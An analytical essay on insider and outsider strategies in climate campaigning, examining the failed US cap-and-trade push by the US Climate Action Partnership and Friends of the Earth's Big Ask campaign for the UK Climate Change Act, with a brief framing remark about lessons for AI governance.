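# Inside and outside strategies in the climate movement and their lessons for AI

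## Insiders, outsiders and how to judge a climate campaign

The climate movement is a loose collection of charities, think tanks, protest groups, investors and lawyers who want governments and companies to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Ronald Reagan signed the first US federal climate legislation in 1987, by Rabe's (2010) account in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on American climate governance. For most of the time since, campaigners have disagreed about which methods to use.

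Some climate campaigners follow an insider strategy: they negotiate with, advise or lobby the companies and officials in power. In the US Climate Action Partnership, for example, environmental groups and large corporations jointly asked Congress for a limit on emissions. Others follow an outsider strategy and apply pressure through protest, mass mobilisation, boycotts or public campaigns, as Extinction Rebellion did when its members blocked roads in London. People trying to govern artificial intelligence face a similar choice between working with the companies that build the most capable systems and campaigning against them, and some have looked to the climate movement for guidance. Whether they can learn from it depends on what the climate campaigns achieved, which is harder to establish than either camp tends to admit.

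### Position, tactics and demands

The terms "insider" and "outsider" come from British political science. *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*, by Marsh, Toke and colleagues, credits them to work that Wyn Grant began publishing in 1978. *Outside Lobbying* (Tresch, 2021) gives the version now common in the field. Inside lobbying means dealing directly with policymakers, on advisory boards, in consultations or through personal contacts. Outside lobbying reaches policymakers indirectly, by stirring up public opinion.

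Used loosely, "insider" and "outsider" blur a group's position (does it have access to decision-makers?), its tactics (does it cooperate or confront?) and its demands (how large a change does it want?). It helps to ask about each separately. Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994), in *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, complained that writers were confusing a group's strategy with its status, and writers still do. A group can behave like an insider for years, sending polite letters and well-researched briefings, and never get a meeting.

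Insulate Britain is a good case of these coming apart. Six members of Extinction Rebellion founded it in 2021, according to UKERC's *Insulate Britain*, a short profile from the UK Energy Research Centre. That September its supporters sat down on the M25, the motorway around London, and poured blue paint on the carriageway. In the Home Office's *Policing Minister statement on Insulate Britain protests* (2021), the minister, Kit Malthouse, told Parliament of the "disruption, danger, and misery" they had caused. So the tactics were about as confrontational as non-violent tactics get, and the government was openly hostile. Yet what Insulate Britain (2021) wanted was home insulation: public money to insulate all social housing by 2025, and a legally binding plan, within four months, to retrofit every other home by 2030. That is an ordinary sort of policy, with lower energy bills as a selling point,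 and it would not have closed down anybody's industry. (The timetable was another matter. Britain had 29 million homes to get through.)

Groups with opposite aims can also lobby in similar ways. LSE's *David and Goliath in Brussels* (2016), based on interviews with over 90 experts inside the European Commission, reports that Greenpeace lobbied much as the car industry's own groups did.

Tresch reports that most groups combine inside and outside lobbying, although outside lobbying has a reputation as the last resort of groups without access to officials. She also reports that in one study of seven European countries, the groups that lobbied most on the inside had the more elaborate public campaigns. "Insider" and "outsider" therefore describe campaigns better than organisations. Combining the two strategies carries a risk, since officials may be less willing to talk to a group that attacks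 them in the press.

### What the campaigners were asking for

Most of the fights in this history are over one of three policies. The policies differ in how they cut emissions and, just as important politically, in who notices the cost.

Under cap-and-trade, the government sets a legal limit on total emissions and divides it into permits that companies can buy and sell. If a permit for one tonne of carbon dioxide trades at $40, a power company that can cut a tonne for $25 will do so and sell the permit it no longer needs. A cement maker that would have to spend $70 to cut a tonne will buy that permit instead. Total emissions stay at the cap, and the cuts happen where they are cheapest. Customers pay through higher prices for electricity and goods, but their bills need not show a separate charge. If the government gives the permits away at the start, as legislators usually prefer, companies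 receive a valuable asset and no money changes hands. Stavins (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Carbon-Pricing Policy*, thinks this helps explain the policy's appeal, because politicians and environmental groups both like policies with visible benefits and obscure costs. American opponents drew attention to the costs by calling it "cap-and-tax".

Under a carbon tax, the government sets a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide, or on the carbon in fuel, and companies decide how much to emit at that price. With a tax of $40, the same power company cuts its tonne and the same cement maker pays. Stavins (2022), in *The Relative Merits of Carbon Pricing Instruments*, finds that taxes and trading systems perform much alike when governments design them to be comparable. The main difference in principle is that a tax fixes the price and lets emissions vary, while a cap does the reverse. The main political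 difference is that everyone can see a tax, because the charge stays in the price of fuel even if the government returns the revenue through rebates or cuts in other taxes. Rabe called carbon taxes perhaps the most desirable policy option and the hardest to adopt politically.

Both kinds of carbon pricing have nonetheless spread. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 such policies, which together cover just over 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne.

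Clean-energy subsidies make the alternatives to fossil fuels cheaper without taxing or restricting fossil fuels themselves. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, for example, offered wind and solar producers a tax credit of about $27.50 for each megawatt-hour they generated, if they met certain labour standards. Subsidies lead firms to build more clean plants, which undercut coal and gas, and emissions fall. Electricity customers see lower prices, and the cost moves, as Burtraw (2023) puts it, from ratepayers to taxpayers, where it is harder to notice within the federal budget. Economists object mainly that cheap power gives nobody a reason to use less of it, and that some of the money goes to people who would have bought solar panels anyway. *Economic Implications of the Climate Provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram, 2023) concludes that subsidies beat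 a carbon tax only if clean technologies get much cheaper as firms gain experience in building them. Campaigners therefore face a trade-off, because a carbon tax is the policy economists tend to rate highest but also the one voters are most likely to notice and resent.

### The radical flank effect

Insiders and outsiders also affect each other. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term "radical flank effect" in 1984 for how a movement's more extreme groups affect its moderate ones. The effect is positive if the moderates gain support and negative if they lose it.

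In the positive version, as Grandy and Hiatt describe it, a charity with a policy paper looks reasonable next to people who block motorways, and a minister may be glad to be seen dealing with the charity. In the negative version, the public doesn't make this distinction. According to The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment transformed the climate*, opponents are as critical of the rest of the movement as they are of its radicals, so the blockade harms the charity too.

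Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines a group as radical by how far people outside the movement see its objectives, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate, so a group can count as radical for its methods alone, as Insulate Britain did. The radical flank effect is the change such a group causes in support for the moderates. A poll showing that the public dislikes a protest group doesn't show whether that support rose or fell. Even a rise in support for the moderates doesn't mean that the law will change.

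### From campaign to emissions

A public campaign is supposed to work through a chain of events. It wins attention, mostly in the media, and that attention shifts public opinion. Public opinion then puts pressure on a government or a company, which makes a decision that lowers emissions. For the reduction to matter, the decision has to last for decades, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for more than a century.

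Evidence for one link in the causal chain does not establish the next. People can hear a lot about a protest and come away disliking its cause, or agree with the cause but vote on other issues. Researchers know a fair amount about the early links because newspaper articles and poll responses are easy to count, but Tresch notes that the effects of outside lobbying on opinion and policy still need more study.

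The later links can fail too, so a campaign can win a policy decision without reducing emissions. In 1998, New Jersey's government ordered emissions cuts in line with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Rabe found that the state's emissions still grew between 1990 and 2007, slightly faster than the national average of 16 percent. Sometimes the cause is how policies interact. Suppose campaigners close a coal plant that is covered by a cap-and-trade system. Other companies buy the permits the plant no longer needs and emit what it would have emitted. Stavins points out that if the cap is binding, the net reduction is zero unless the closure pushes the permit price down to a legal minimum.

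Carbon pricing policies do not always last. Canada abolished its federal fuel charge from April 2025, and this was the main reason carbon tax revenue worldwide fell by 20 percent that year, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

Insiders often skip the first half of the chain. A lobbyist can persuade a minister in private without headlines or a shift in the polls, so it would be unfair to mark an insider campaign down for lacking them. But a seat on an advisory board, like a front-page photograph, comes before the decision and is not itself a result. From the decision onwards, the same tests apply to insiders and outsiders.

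### What would have happened anyway

Emissions that fall after a campaign might have fallen without it. The campaign's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the campaign. This difference can be much smaller than the total fall in emissions. Bistline and colleagues cite modelling, done before Congress repealed part of the Inflation Reduction Act, that projected American emissions in 2030 at 32 to 42 percent below their 2005 level. Only 6 to 11 percentage points of that fall came from the Act, and the rest was projected to happen without it.

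Researchers can't observe a counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a targeted group with the change in a similar untargeted group. In a hypothetical example, a campaign targets 20 coal plants and leaves 20 similar plants alone. The numbers are invented and show average emissions per plant in millions of tonnes a year.

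| | Before the campaign | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted plants | 5.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Untargeted plants | 4.8 | 3.9 | −0.9 |

The estimated effect of the campaign is a cut of 0.6 million tonnes per plant. The targeted plants cut 1.5 million tonnes each, which is the figure the campaigners will report in their press release. But the plants that nobody campaigned against also cut 0.9 million, perhaps because gas got cheaper, and the targeted plants would presumably have cut the same amount without the campaign.

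The estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the campaign. If the campaigners chose old plants that were already losing money, as sensible campaigners with a small staff would, those plants might have cut 1.3 million tonnes on their own. The true effect would then be 0.2 million tonnes, and the estimate would be three times the true effect. It helps to check whether the two groups were following the same trend before the campaign began, but this cannot rule out a difference that appeared later.

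The groups can also affect each other. The estimate will be too high if the untargeted plants generate more to replace the lost electricity, and too low if their owners get scared and start closing units as well.

For many of the largest questions, even this much is not possible. A country passes a framework climate law once, and nobody can observe what would have happened there without the campaign. Historians have to work from the order of events, the documents and the recollections of the people involved, many of whom have a stake in the answer.

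Campaign groups have a strong incentive to claim victories, which help persuade members that the group is worth supporting. Insiders have the same incentive, and their claims are harder to check because few people see what happens in their meetings. Governments also claim credit. Michigan's emissions grew by less than 1 percent between 1990 and 2007, largely because emissions from its manufacturing fell by 32 percent, and the state had almost no climate policy until 2008. Rabe still expected its representatives in Washington to ask for credit.

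Credit is hardest to assign when an outcome has several causes at once. The recession of the late 2000s cut emissions in many countries just as their climate policies were taking effect, and cheap gas was hurting American coal plants while campaigners were trying to close them. Dividing the credit may not even be possible. Suppose a coal plant closes because gas is cheap and campaigners have blocked the permit for its repairs, and neither would have closed it alone. The gas producers and the campaigners can each truthfully say that the plant would still be running without them, so adding up their claims would count the same closure twice.

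## The US Climate Action Partnership and the failure of cap-and-trade, 2007–2010

Between 2007 and 2010, the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of American environmental groups and large companies, tried to get a national cap-and-trade law through Congress. The House passed a bill, but the Senate never voted on one, and the United States still has no national cap on carbon emissions. Blame for the failure is hard to assign, and participants still disagree about whether the insider strategy was a mistake or a reasonable bet that lost.

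### Krupp's bet on business

Fred Krupp took over the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), then a faltering organisation, at 30. In November 1986 he published an article in the Wall Street Journal that became the founding statement of the insider approach. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013), a political scientist's post-mortem on the cap-and-trade campaign, summarises his argument. Early environmentalists had conserved beautiful places, and their successors had punished polluters. Krupp wanted a third stage in which environmentalists would work with business and use markets to pursue growth and a cleaner environment together.

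President George H. W. Bush had promised to deal with acid rain, caused by sulphur dioxide from Midwestern power plants. Krupp joined the White House and Jim Rogers, an electricity executive, in backing a trading system for sulphur permits, which Congress adopted in 1990. *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013), a history of the campaign for climate legislation based on more than 75 interviews, reports that sulphur dioxide pollution fell by 64 percent. The reduction cost less than $2 billion, compared with the $6.1 billion the government had predicted.

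Taxes did much worse. In 1993 the House narrowly passed an energy tax, which industry lobbying then helped to defeat. At the next election, voters voted out 27 of the Democrats who had supported it, and the big environmental groups concluded that an energy tax was too dangerous to propose again.

Emissions trading was the remaining option. The Senate rejected a carbon cap by 55 votes to 43 in 2003, and by 60 to 38 in 2005. In 2008 a third bill won 48 votes to 36, but it needed 60 to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill by refusing to end debate. Supporters were still optimistic, because they believed that six absent senators would have voted with them if it had mattered, and they expected the 2008 elections to bring in more supporters. John McCain, the Republican who had co-sponsored the first two bills, did not return from his presidential campaign to vote on the third.

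### Why companies joined, and why some left

USCAP grew out of conversations that began in 2004 between Krupp and the heads of the World Resources Institute and General Electric. From July 2006 the members' staff met at a mediation firm in Washington, where they had to reach consensus on every point. The coalition went public in January 2007. By the end of 2008 it had 32 members, including companies such as Duke Energy, BP, ConocoPhillips and DuPont, as well as five of the country's most prominent environmental groups.

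The companies seem to have acted mainly out of defensiveness, because they thought regulation was coming and wanted to help write it. "You're either at the table or on the menu," Michael Parr of DuPont told Bartosiewicz and Miley. The alternative to new legislation began to look worse in April 2007, when the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate carbon dioxide under existing law. A national carbon market could replace EPA rules that might change with every president, and save companies from dealing with 50 different state policies.

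Some members also expected to make money. General Electric was the country's largest maker of wind turbines, and DuPont supplied materials for them. A company can even gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more, a motive economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose coal plants set the price of electricity and a permit to emit one tonne costs $20. A coal plant emits roughly a tonne per megawatt-hour, so the price of electricity rises by about $20 per megawatt-hour. A gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes, so it pays $8 for permits, sells at the higher price and gains $12. The head of Murray Energy, a coal-mining company, accused USCAP's chief executives of something similar, complaining that the policy would help their profits and damage the economy.

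Companies that joined USCAP could keep funding groups that opposed climate legislation. Many members also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, the National Association of Manufacturers or the US Chamber of Commerce, all of which opposed it. This was not necessarily bad faith, since companies join trade associations for many reasons. But it gave them two ways to protect themselves. They could use USCAP to make the bill as favourable as possible, and their trade associations could try to defeat it.

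The environmental groups had no such hedge, and Skocpol argues that this made the bargaining lopsided. In her account, Krupp had built his career on deals with business and could not let this one collapse, so the environmentalists kept making concessions. She infers this from the incentives and the concessions, and at least the concessions are documented.

The coalition also never agreed on very much. Only six companies and three environmental groups among the 32 members supported the 2008 Senate bill. Caterpillar, a construction machinery maker, withdrew its support for the House bill on the day of the 2009 vote. ConocoPhillips also opposed the bill because it thought oil refiners were getting too few free permits. Both companies and BP's American arm left USCAP in February 2010.

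### Paying for votes with permits

USCAP published its blueprint on 15 January 2009, five days before Barack Obama became president. It proposed cutting emissions by up to 80 percent from 2005 levels by 2050, with most of the cuts coming late and many permits given out for free at the start. The National Wildlife Federation had already left the coalition because it thought the compromise was too weak.

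Obama had campaigned on selling every permit, so that no company could pollute for free. Krupp told Henry Waxman, the Democrat in charge of the bill in the House, that the companies would be flexible about the size of the cuts if they got free permits. Waxman was reportedly a little surprised to hear this from an environmentalist. He then met with individual companies to settle how many permits each industry would receive. The committee's bill gave away 85 percent of the permits, mostly to the electricity sector, and auctioned the rest to help low- and middle-income households with their energy bills.

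The free permits cost the public the revenue from selling them, but they did not loosen the cap. Offsets were a more direct threat to the climate. They let a company pay to reduce emissions elsewhere, such as by protecting a forest abroad, instead of reducing its own. The first draft of the bill allowed two billion tons of offsets. If those reductions would have happened anyway, emissions end up above the cap.

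Giving away permits may have won votes that the bill needed. *How Disagreement Regarding Climate Change Affects Federal and State Efforts to Address It* (Landry, 2013) fits a model of House bargaining to the bill and the actual votes. In the model, no bill would have passed if every legislator's district had received an equal share of permits. Permits went to industries, and the industries that mattered to wavering members were often concentrated in opponents' districts too, so members who voted no received more permits on average than members who voted yes. Landry puts the free share at about 99 percent until 2025, apparently because he includes the permits set aside for low-income consumers. The study is a working paper and its model rests on a single vote, but its results fit what the participants remember.

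Changes to Waxman's first draft lost the bill support from the left. Greenpeace had called that draft a good first step, but in May it opposed the committee's version, as did Friends of the Earth. On 26 June 2009 the House passed the bill, known as Waxman–Markey after its two sponsors, by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and more than 40 Democrats voted against.

### The Senate

Opponents immediately said the bill would cost a household up to $3,100 a year, a figure that Democrats disputed. Over the summer, members of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that had appeared that February, shouted down Democrats at public meetings. In a poll that May, only 24 percent of voters could say that cap-and-trade had to do with the environment.

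The environmental groups had no comparable operation ready. Their main field campaign, Clean Energy Works, started only after the House vote. It eventually put about 200 organisers into 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertising, with a slogan about jobs, pollution and security. Its director told Bartosiewicz and Miley that it did not lobby for the bill and aimed only to make senators more comfortable passing something.

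In the Senate, Republicans boycotted the committee vote on the first version of the bill. John Kerry, a Democrat, then tried to write another version with the Republican Lindsey Graham and the independent Joe Lieberman, offering more nuclear power and offshore oil drilling in exchange for a cap on emissions. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts, which deprived the Democrats of their sixtieth vote. On 20 April a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made offshore drilling an awkward concession. Two days later Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, put immigration ahead of climate, and Graham withdrew from the negotiations. No other Republican had joined him, and Senate Democrats abandoned the effort on 22 July.

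### Skocpol's diagnosis

Skocpol thinks USCAP's plan relied on an untested assumption that business had great influence over Republicans. USCAP expected its corporate members to bring Republican votes, which it needed because Democrats from coal and oil states would vote no. But by 2009, Republican politicians had more to fear from conservative activists and donors, who could defeat them in a primary, than they had to gain by pleasing companies like Duke Energy.

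Her best evidence comes from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores members of Congress out of 100 on their votes. The gap between the average Democrat's score and the average Republican's grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. McCain, on whom the environmental groups were counting, scored even lower than his party's leaders in Congress from 2007 to 2009. The League chooses which votes to count and added more climate votes over time, so some of the widening may come from stricter scoring. Still, the environmental groups could have seen the growing partisan divide in their own movement's scorecards.

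Voters were less divided than politicians. On Skocpol's account, conservative think tanks had spent years casting doubt on climate science, and from 2007 Fox News and talk radio spread that doubt to ordinary Republicans. This is the most contested part of her argument. The Daily Beast's *Why Did Cap and Trade Fail?* called it wildly implausible, arguing that conservatives had never been indifferent to carbon taxes. Whether Republican voters' hostility was new or long-standing, USCAP's plan gave their senators no protection from it.

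She also argues that an ordinary family could not easily see what it would get from the bill, which was a set of deals between companies, environmental groups and regional industries and ran to more than 1,400 pages. A rival 39-page Senate bill from the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins would have auctioned all the permits and paid a family of four an average of $1,100 a year. The large environmental groups treated it as a distraction, and it fizzled out in the spring of 2010.

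Skocpol favours something like the Cantwell–Collins approach for the next attempt. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which commissioned both her report and Bartosiewicz and Miley's, had also supported that approach, so it was not a neutral sponsor, though the journalists had full editorial freedom.

### The health reform comparison

Skocpol compares the climate campaign with the campaign for Obama's health insurance law to show that organised public support could have made a difference. Congress considered both bills under the same president and during the same recession, and the Tea Party attacked both. The health bill still became law in March 2010.

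She gives part of the credit to Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer organisations and community groups. It raised $47 million, much less than foundations and donors put into the climate effort, and began organising in 2008, before Obama's election. It built networks in all 50 states so that members of Congress would hear from organised groups in their own districts. Its members agreed on detailed demands, above all a government-run insurance plan that would compete with private insurers. They did not get it, but when Brown's victory put the whole law in danger, they dropped the demand and kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest. The climate bill had no such network behind it in the spring of 2010, and the environmental groups were by then divided.

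Skocpol's comparison with health reform is suggestive, but it can't support her whole conclusion. Democrats had wanted health reform for decades, and every member of their Senate caucus voted for it on Christmas Eve 2009. They needed no Republican votes, whereas Skocpol herself says the climate bill always did. The health bill had also cleared the Senate before Scott Brown won his seat, so supporters then only had to hold House Democrats together and settle the final changes by simple majority. Health Care for America Now (HCAN) was well placed to help with that. A climate version of HCAN would have had to move coal-state Democrats or frightened Republicans, and Skocpol's own account of the Tea Party suggests that Republicans would not have listened.

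HCAN's influence on the health law is also in some doubt. Skocpol and a colleague interviewed people who had worked on the law, and those in Washington, especially in the Senate, dismissed HCAN's contribution. She thinks they underrated it, and she may be right, because insiders often overlook pressure on politicians from their constituents. But the health and climate bills differed in so many ways that nobody can separate the effect of the organising from the effect of the subject. Skocpol has strong evidence that USCAP misjudged the Republicans, but much weaker evidence that a popular movement would have rescued the climate bill.

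### Was it a near miss?

Several of her critics think the bill came close to passing. David Roberts, who covered the fight for the environmental news site Grist, agreed with most of her account but argued that the bill would have passed without the filibuster or if the recession had come at another time, and that everyone would then have praised USCAP's strategy.

The filibuster is the most serious of these points because there was a way round it. Congress can pass budget measures by simple majority, through a procedure called reconciliation. Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, insisted that the bill had 51 votes and that Obama could have forced a vote. Skocpol, replying in Grist, found no evidence for this and pointed out that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out the procedure for climate legislation. Many of them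 did not want to cast a vote that could decide whether the bill passed.

But Bartosiewicz and Miley retell a story from Eric Pooley's book *The Climate War*, in which Reid indicated to Krupp and Rogers in March 2009 that he might try reconciliation, and the two men talked him out of it. If that is right, the insiders helped rule out the only route that did not depend on Republicans, which Democrats used in 2022 to pass the Inflation Reduction Act without any Republican votes. Given the April vote, reconciliation might have been ruled out anyway. A popular campaign could have been most useful in a fight over reconciliation, since its targets would have been Democrats worried about their own voters.

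The recession hurt cap-and-trade's chances, though it is hard to say how much. It made USCAP's corporate members nervous and any talk of higher energy prices easier to attack. But the House passed Waxman–Markey during the recession, and Congress passed an expensive health law soon after.

Obama put health reform ahead of climate legislation, and his staff gave the environmental groups little guidance. He did call wavering House members before the climate vote, months before he made a similar effort for health reform. When environmental leaders asked for more help in the Senate, his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them to get him some Republicans. Roberts and Skocpol both doubt that Obama could have changed the outcome. Krupp had been courting Republicans for 20 years and could not persuade them, so it seems unlikely that Obama could have.

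The Senate never voted on the bill, so nobody knows how many votes short it was. The economist Kyle Meng puts it at a handful in *Political lobbying and climate policy*, an article from emLab, his research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. That may have been true of some version of the bill at some point, but by the summer of 2010 no Republican senator was willing to support any version.

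### What the lobbying did

Some campaigners blamed industry. At a symposium on Skocpol's report, described in Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation*, Mary Anne Hitt of the Sierra Club said that cap-and-trade had failed because of the coal lobby. Industry did spend far more on lobbying than environmental groups. Oil and gas companies spent $175 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in 2009, 30 percent more than in 2008, when environmental groups spent $19.2 million. Tax law limited how much lobbying most of these groups could do.

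However, the amount companies spent on lobbying does not show how much influence they had, and they lobbied on both sides. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, tried to measure the net effect. They first estimated how much the bill would change each publicly listed company's share value, to identify likely winners and losers. This meant they did not have to rely on companies' statements about their own interests, as DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds* (2019) explains. They then compared these estimates with lobbying records and found that companies with more at stake spent more. In total, companies spent over $700 million lobbying for or against the bill, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

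Lobbying by expected losers was more effective than lobbying by expected winners. Meng and Rode used this result in a game-theoretic model in which companies decide how much to spend based partly on what others will do. They calculated that lobbying overall lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points (from 55 to 42 percent, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*). They put the expected cost to society at $60 billion, which implies that they valued the law at roughly $460 billion.

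The 13-point estimate depends on the model, and because the method uses share prices, it leaves out private companies such as Koch Industries, whose owners were among the bill's most determined opponents. Even if the estimate is right, lobbying only partly explains the bill's failure, because the bill would have had little better than an even chance without any lobbying. The estimate still counts against USCAP's theory of influence. The coalition recruited companies that hoped to do well under a cap and relied on them to persuade Congress, but these companies were the less effective lobbyists.

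Meng and Rode draw a different practical lesson than Skocpol does. In emLab's summary of the findings, they suggest that legislators could improve a future bill's chances by choosing more carefully which companies get free permits. Waxman had tried to do this by negotiating with one industry at a time, and that got his bill through the House by seven votes.

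## The Big Ask campaign and the UK Climate Change Act 2008

While USCAP's members were bargaining in Washington, the British environmental group Friends of the Earth was getting its supporters to send postcards to their members of Parliament. It wanted a law requiring the government to cut emissions every year, and the Climate Change Act of 2008 gave it most of what it wanted. Its campaign, the Big Ask, used outside tactics such as concerts and celebrity support, but Friends of the Earth also drafted a bill and privately lobbied people close to the Conservative leader. All the main parties voted for the Act, but the Conservatives now promise to repeal it.

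### A budget instead of a target

In 2004 the Labour government aimed to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2010. Emissions had fallen through most of the 1990s, as gas replaced coal in power stations, and then levelled off. Bryony Worthington, a climate campaigner at Friends of the Earth, followed the annual figures and thought the government would miss its target. She also thought that hitting it would prove little, according to an interview reported in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* (Carter and Childs, 2018). Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that builds up over the years, and a target for 2010 did not limit emissions in 2009.

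Suppose two countries each emit 560 million tonnes in 2005 and promise to reach 480 million in 2010. One cuts steadily and the other waits until the last year. These numbers are invented.

| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cuts | 544 | 528 | 512 | 496 | 480 | 2,560 |
| One late cut | 560 | 560 | 560 | 560 | 480 | 2,720 |

Both countries hit the target, but the second emits 160 million tonnes more, a third of a year's emissions at the 2010 rate. Either could also let emissions rise again in 2011. Worthington's solution, borrowed from the Kyoto Protocol, was a carbon budget, which limits total emissions over five years. If the budget were 2,560 million tonnes, the second country would have used 2,240 million by the end of 2009, leaving only 320 million for the final year. She wanted nine or ten such budgets, covering every year to 2050.

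The campaign's public demand was simpler. It wanted a law requiring the government to cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 3 percent every year, which would reduce them to about a quarter of their starting level over 45 years. Friends of the Earth hoped annual targets would stop politicians from delaying cuts while they waited for a miraculous technology, or from blaming their predecessors.

The campaigners deliberately did not specify how the government should cut emissions. They did not rule out nuclear power, because a row over reactors would have distracted from the bill. An MP who wanted nuclear plants and one who wanted wind farms could both support it. The bill also imposed no immediate cost on anyone. Waxman had to settle which industries would pay before he could get his bill through the House, whereas the Big Ask left that argument to later governments.

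### From postcards to the Queen's Speech

Friends of the Earth took the idea to other environmental groups in February 2005. Greenpeace rejected it at first but later came to support it, while WWF and the bird charity RSPB preferred to wait and see. Friends of the Earth went ahead alone and closed many of its other campaigns to free up staff.

Martyn Williams, Friends of the Earth's parliamentary campaigner, wrote a two-page draft bill that required annual emissions cuts, annual reports to Parliament and deductions from ministers' pay if they repeatedly missed the targets. Three well-known backbenchers introduced it in 2005: Labour's Michael Meacher and the Conservative John Gummer, both former environment ministers, and the Liberal Democrat Norman Baker. The campaigners knew that only the government could pass a law on this scale, but the bill gave supporters a specific text to ask for and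 a sponsor in each of the three main parties.

Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead, launched the campaign that May. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, said that a new law was unnecessary. Local groups then tried to persuade MPs to sign an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that has no legal force but shows how much support an idea has. About 200 postcards from constituents seemed to be enough to get an MP's signature, so the groups tried to get that many sent to as many MPs as possible. By November 2006, 130,000 people had asked their MP to support the bill, an average of about 200 for each of the 646 seats. In the end 412 MPs signed, including a majority in every party.

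Some ministers welcomed the pressure. In December 2005 Gordon Brown, the chancellor, invited environmental groups to Downing Street and advised them to mobilise the public to make it easier for the government to act.

That same month the Conservatives elected David Cameron as their leader. He chose the environment as a way to soften the party's image. Friends of the Earth cultivated people around him, and on 1 September 2006 he shared a platform with its director to call for a climate bill. The Liberal Democrats' environment spokesman declared his support on the same day.

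David Miliband, who had replaced Beckett, had been unenthusiastic about a bill and had suggested personal carbon budgets instead. Now he said in private, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." Within six weeks of Cameron's announcement, he told Parliament that the government would legislate. On 15 November the bill appeared in the Queen's Speech, which sets out the government's programme.

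Miliband recruited Worthington to help draft the bill. The government's first version, published in March 2007, aimed to cut emissions by 60 percent by 2050. Friends of the Earth wanted an 80 percent cut, annual targets, and aviation and shipping included. In June 2008 more than 80 Labour MPs backed the 80 percent target and the inclusion of aviation and shipping, and the government accepted both that October on the advice of its new Committee on Climate Change. But the first five carbon budgets left room for emissions from aviation and shipping without formally counting them. Westminster Brief's *Climate Change*, a record of a Commons debate, shows that in June 2026 ministers were still presenting the regulations to count them.

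The government rejected annual targets. Miliband called them "silly", because a cold winter could push emissions over the limit. Worthington also thought they had become a distraction from her original idea of a steady path. On 28 October 2008 the Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3.

### Who gets the credit?

Mike Childs, who co-wrote the main study of the campaign, helped to organise it and still worked for Friends of the Earth when he wrote about it. The study discloses this, and other sources support its favourable assessment of the campaign. Miliband publicly credited Friends of the Earth when he announced the bill, and many of those involved in the decision agreed at a later reunion held by the Institute for Government, a think tank.

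*Explaining Radical Policy Change* (Carter and Jacobs 2014) gives ministers a larger role. Tony Blair, the prime minister, was pushing climate change as an international issue in 2004, before the campaign began, and he encouraged a group of business leaders to write him a public letter demanding action. This study has an insider author too, since Michael Jacobs was Gordon Brown's adviser on climate policy from 2004 to 2010. The two studies agree on the main points: Friends of the Earth supplied the policy, and Cameron's support made the government adopt it. But Neil Carter co-wrote both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Every person Carter and Jacobs interviewed called Cameron's role critical.

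The order of events suggests that the postcards alone were not enough. By September 2006, 380 MPs had signed the petition and the government still had not agreed to a bill, but it agreed within weeks once Cameron had made the issue a contest between the parties. Friends of the Earth can claim more credit for the law's content than for the government's decision to introduce it. Cameron could have picked another green cause, and Miliband himself preferred something quite different. It is unclear whether Cameron would have backed a bill that hundreds of MPs had not already endorsed.

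Similar campaigns did worse in other conditions. Friends of the Earth had earlier lobbied MPs through their constituents for bills on home energy and road traffic, with much less success. From 2008 its sister groups in seven European countries lobbied for national climate laws. In Hungary more than 400 civil society groups supported a draft bill, but the government withdrew it just before the 2010 election. The financial crisis had made climate change less of a political priority, and the groups outside Britain were smaller. Campaigners also found it harder to pressure individual legislators in countries where people vote for party lists.

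### How the Act works

The Act set a legally binding target for 2050, originally an 80 percent cut from 1990 levels, which Theresa May's Conservative government raised to net zero in 2019. To meet it, the government must set five-year carbon budgets about 12 years in advance, and Parliament votes on each one. The Climate Change Committee, as the advisory body is now known, recommends the size of each budget and reports on progress every year. Ministers must respond to its reports but can reject its advice. They must also prepare policies capable of meeting the budgets, but they choose which ones. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) notes that Cameron had wanted to let the committee set the targets, and that Labour refused.

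The Act's sanctions are weak. It left out the proposed deductions from ministers' pay, and no minister faces a fine for missing a carbon budget. Campaigners can ask the courts to check whether the government has followed the law. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's plan for meeting the sixth budget was unlawful because it lacked detail, and in May 2024 it ruled the replacement plan unlawful too. Both rulings required the government to write a new plan but did not require it to cut emissions.

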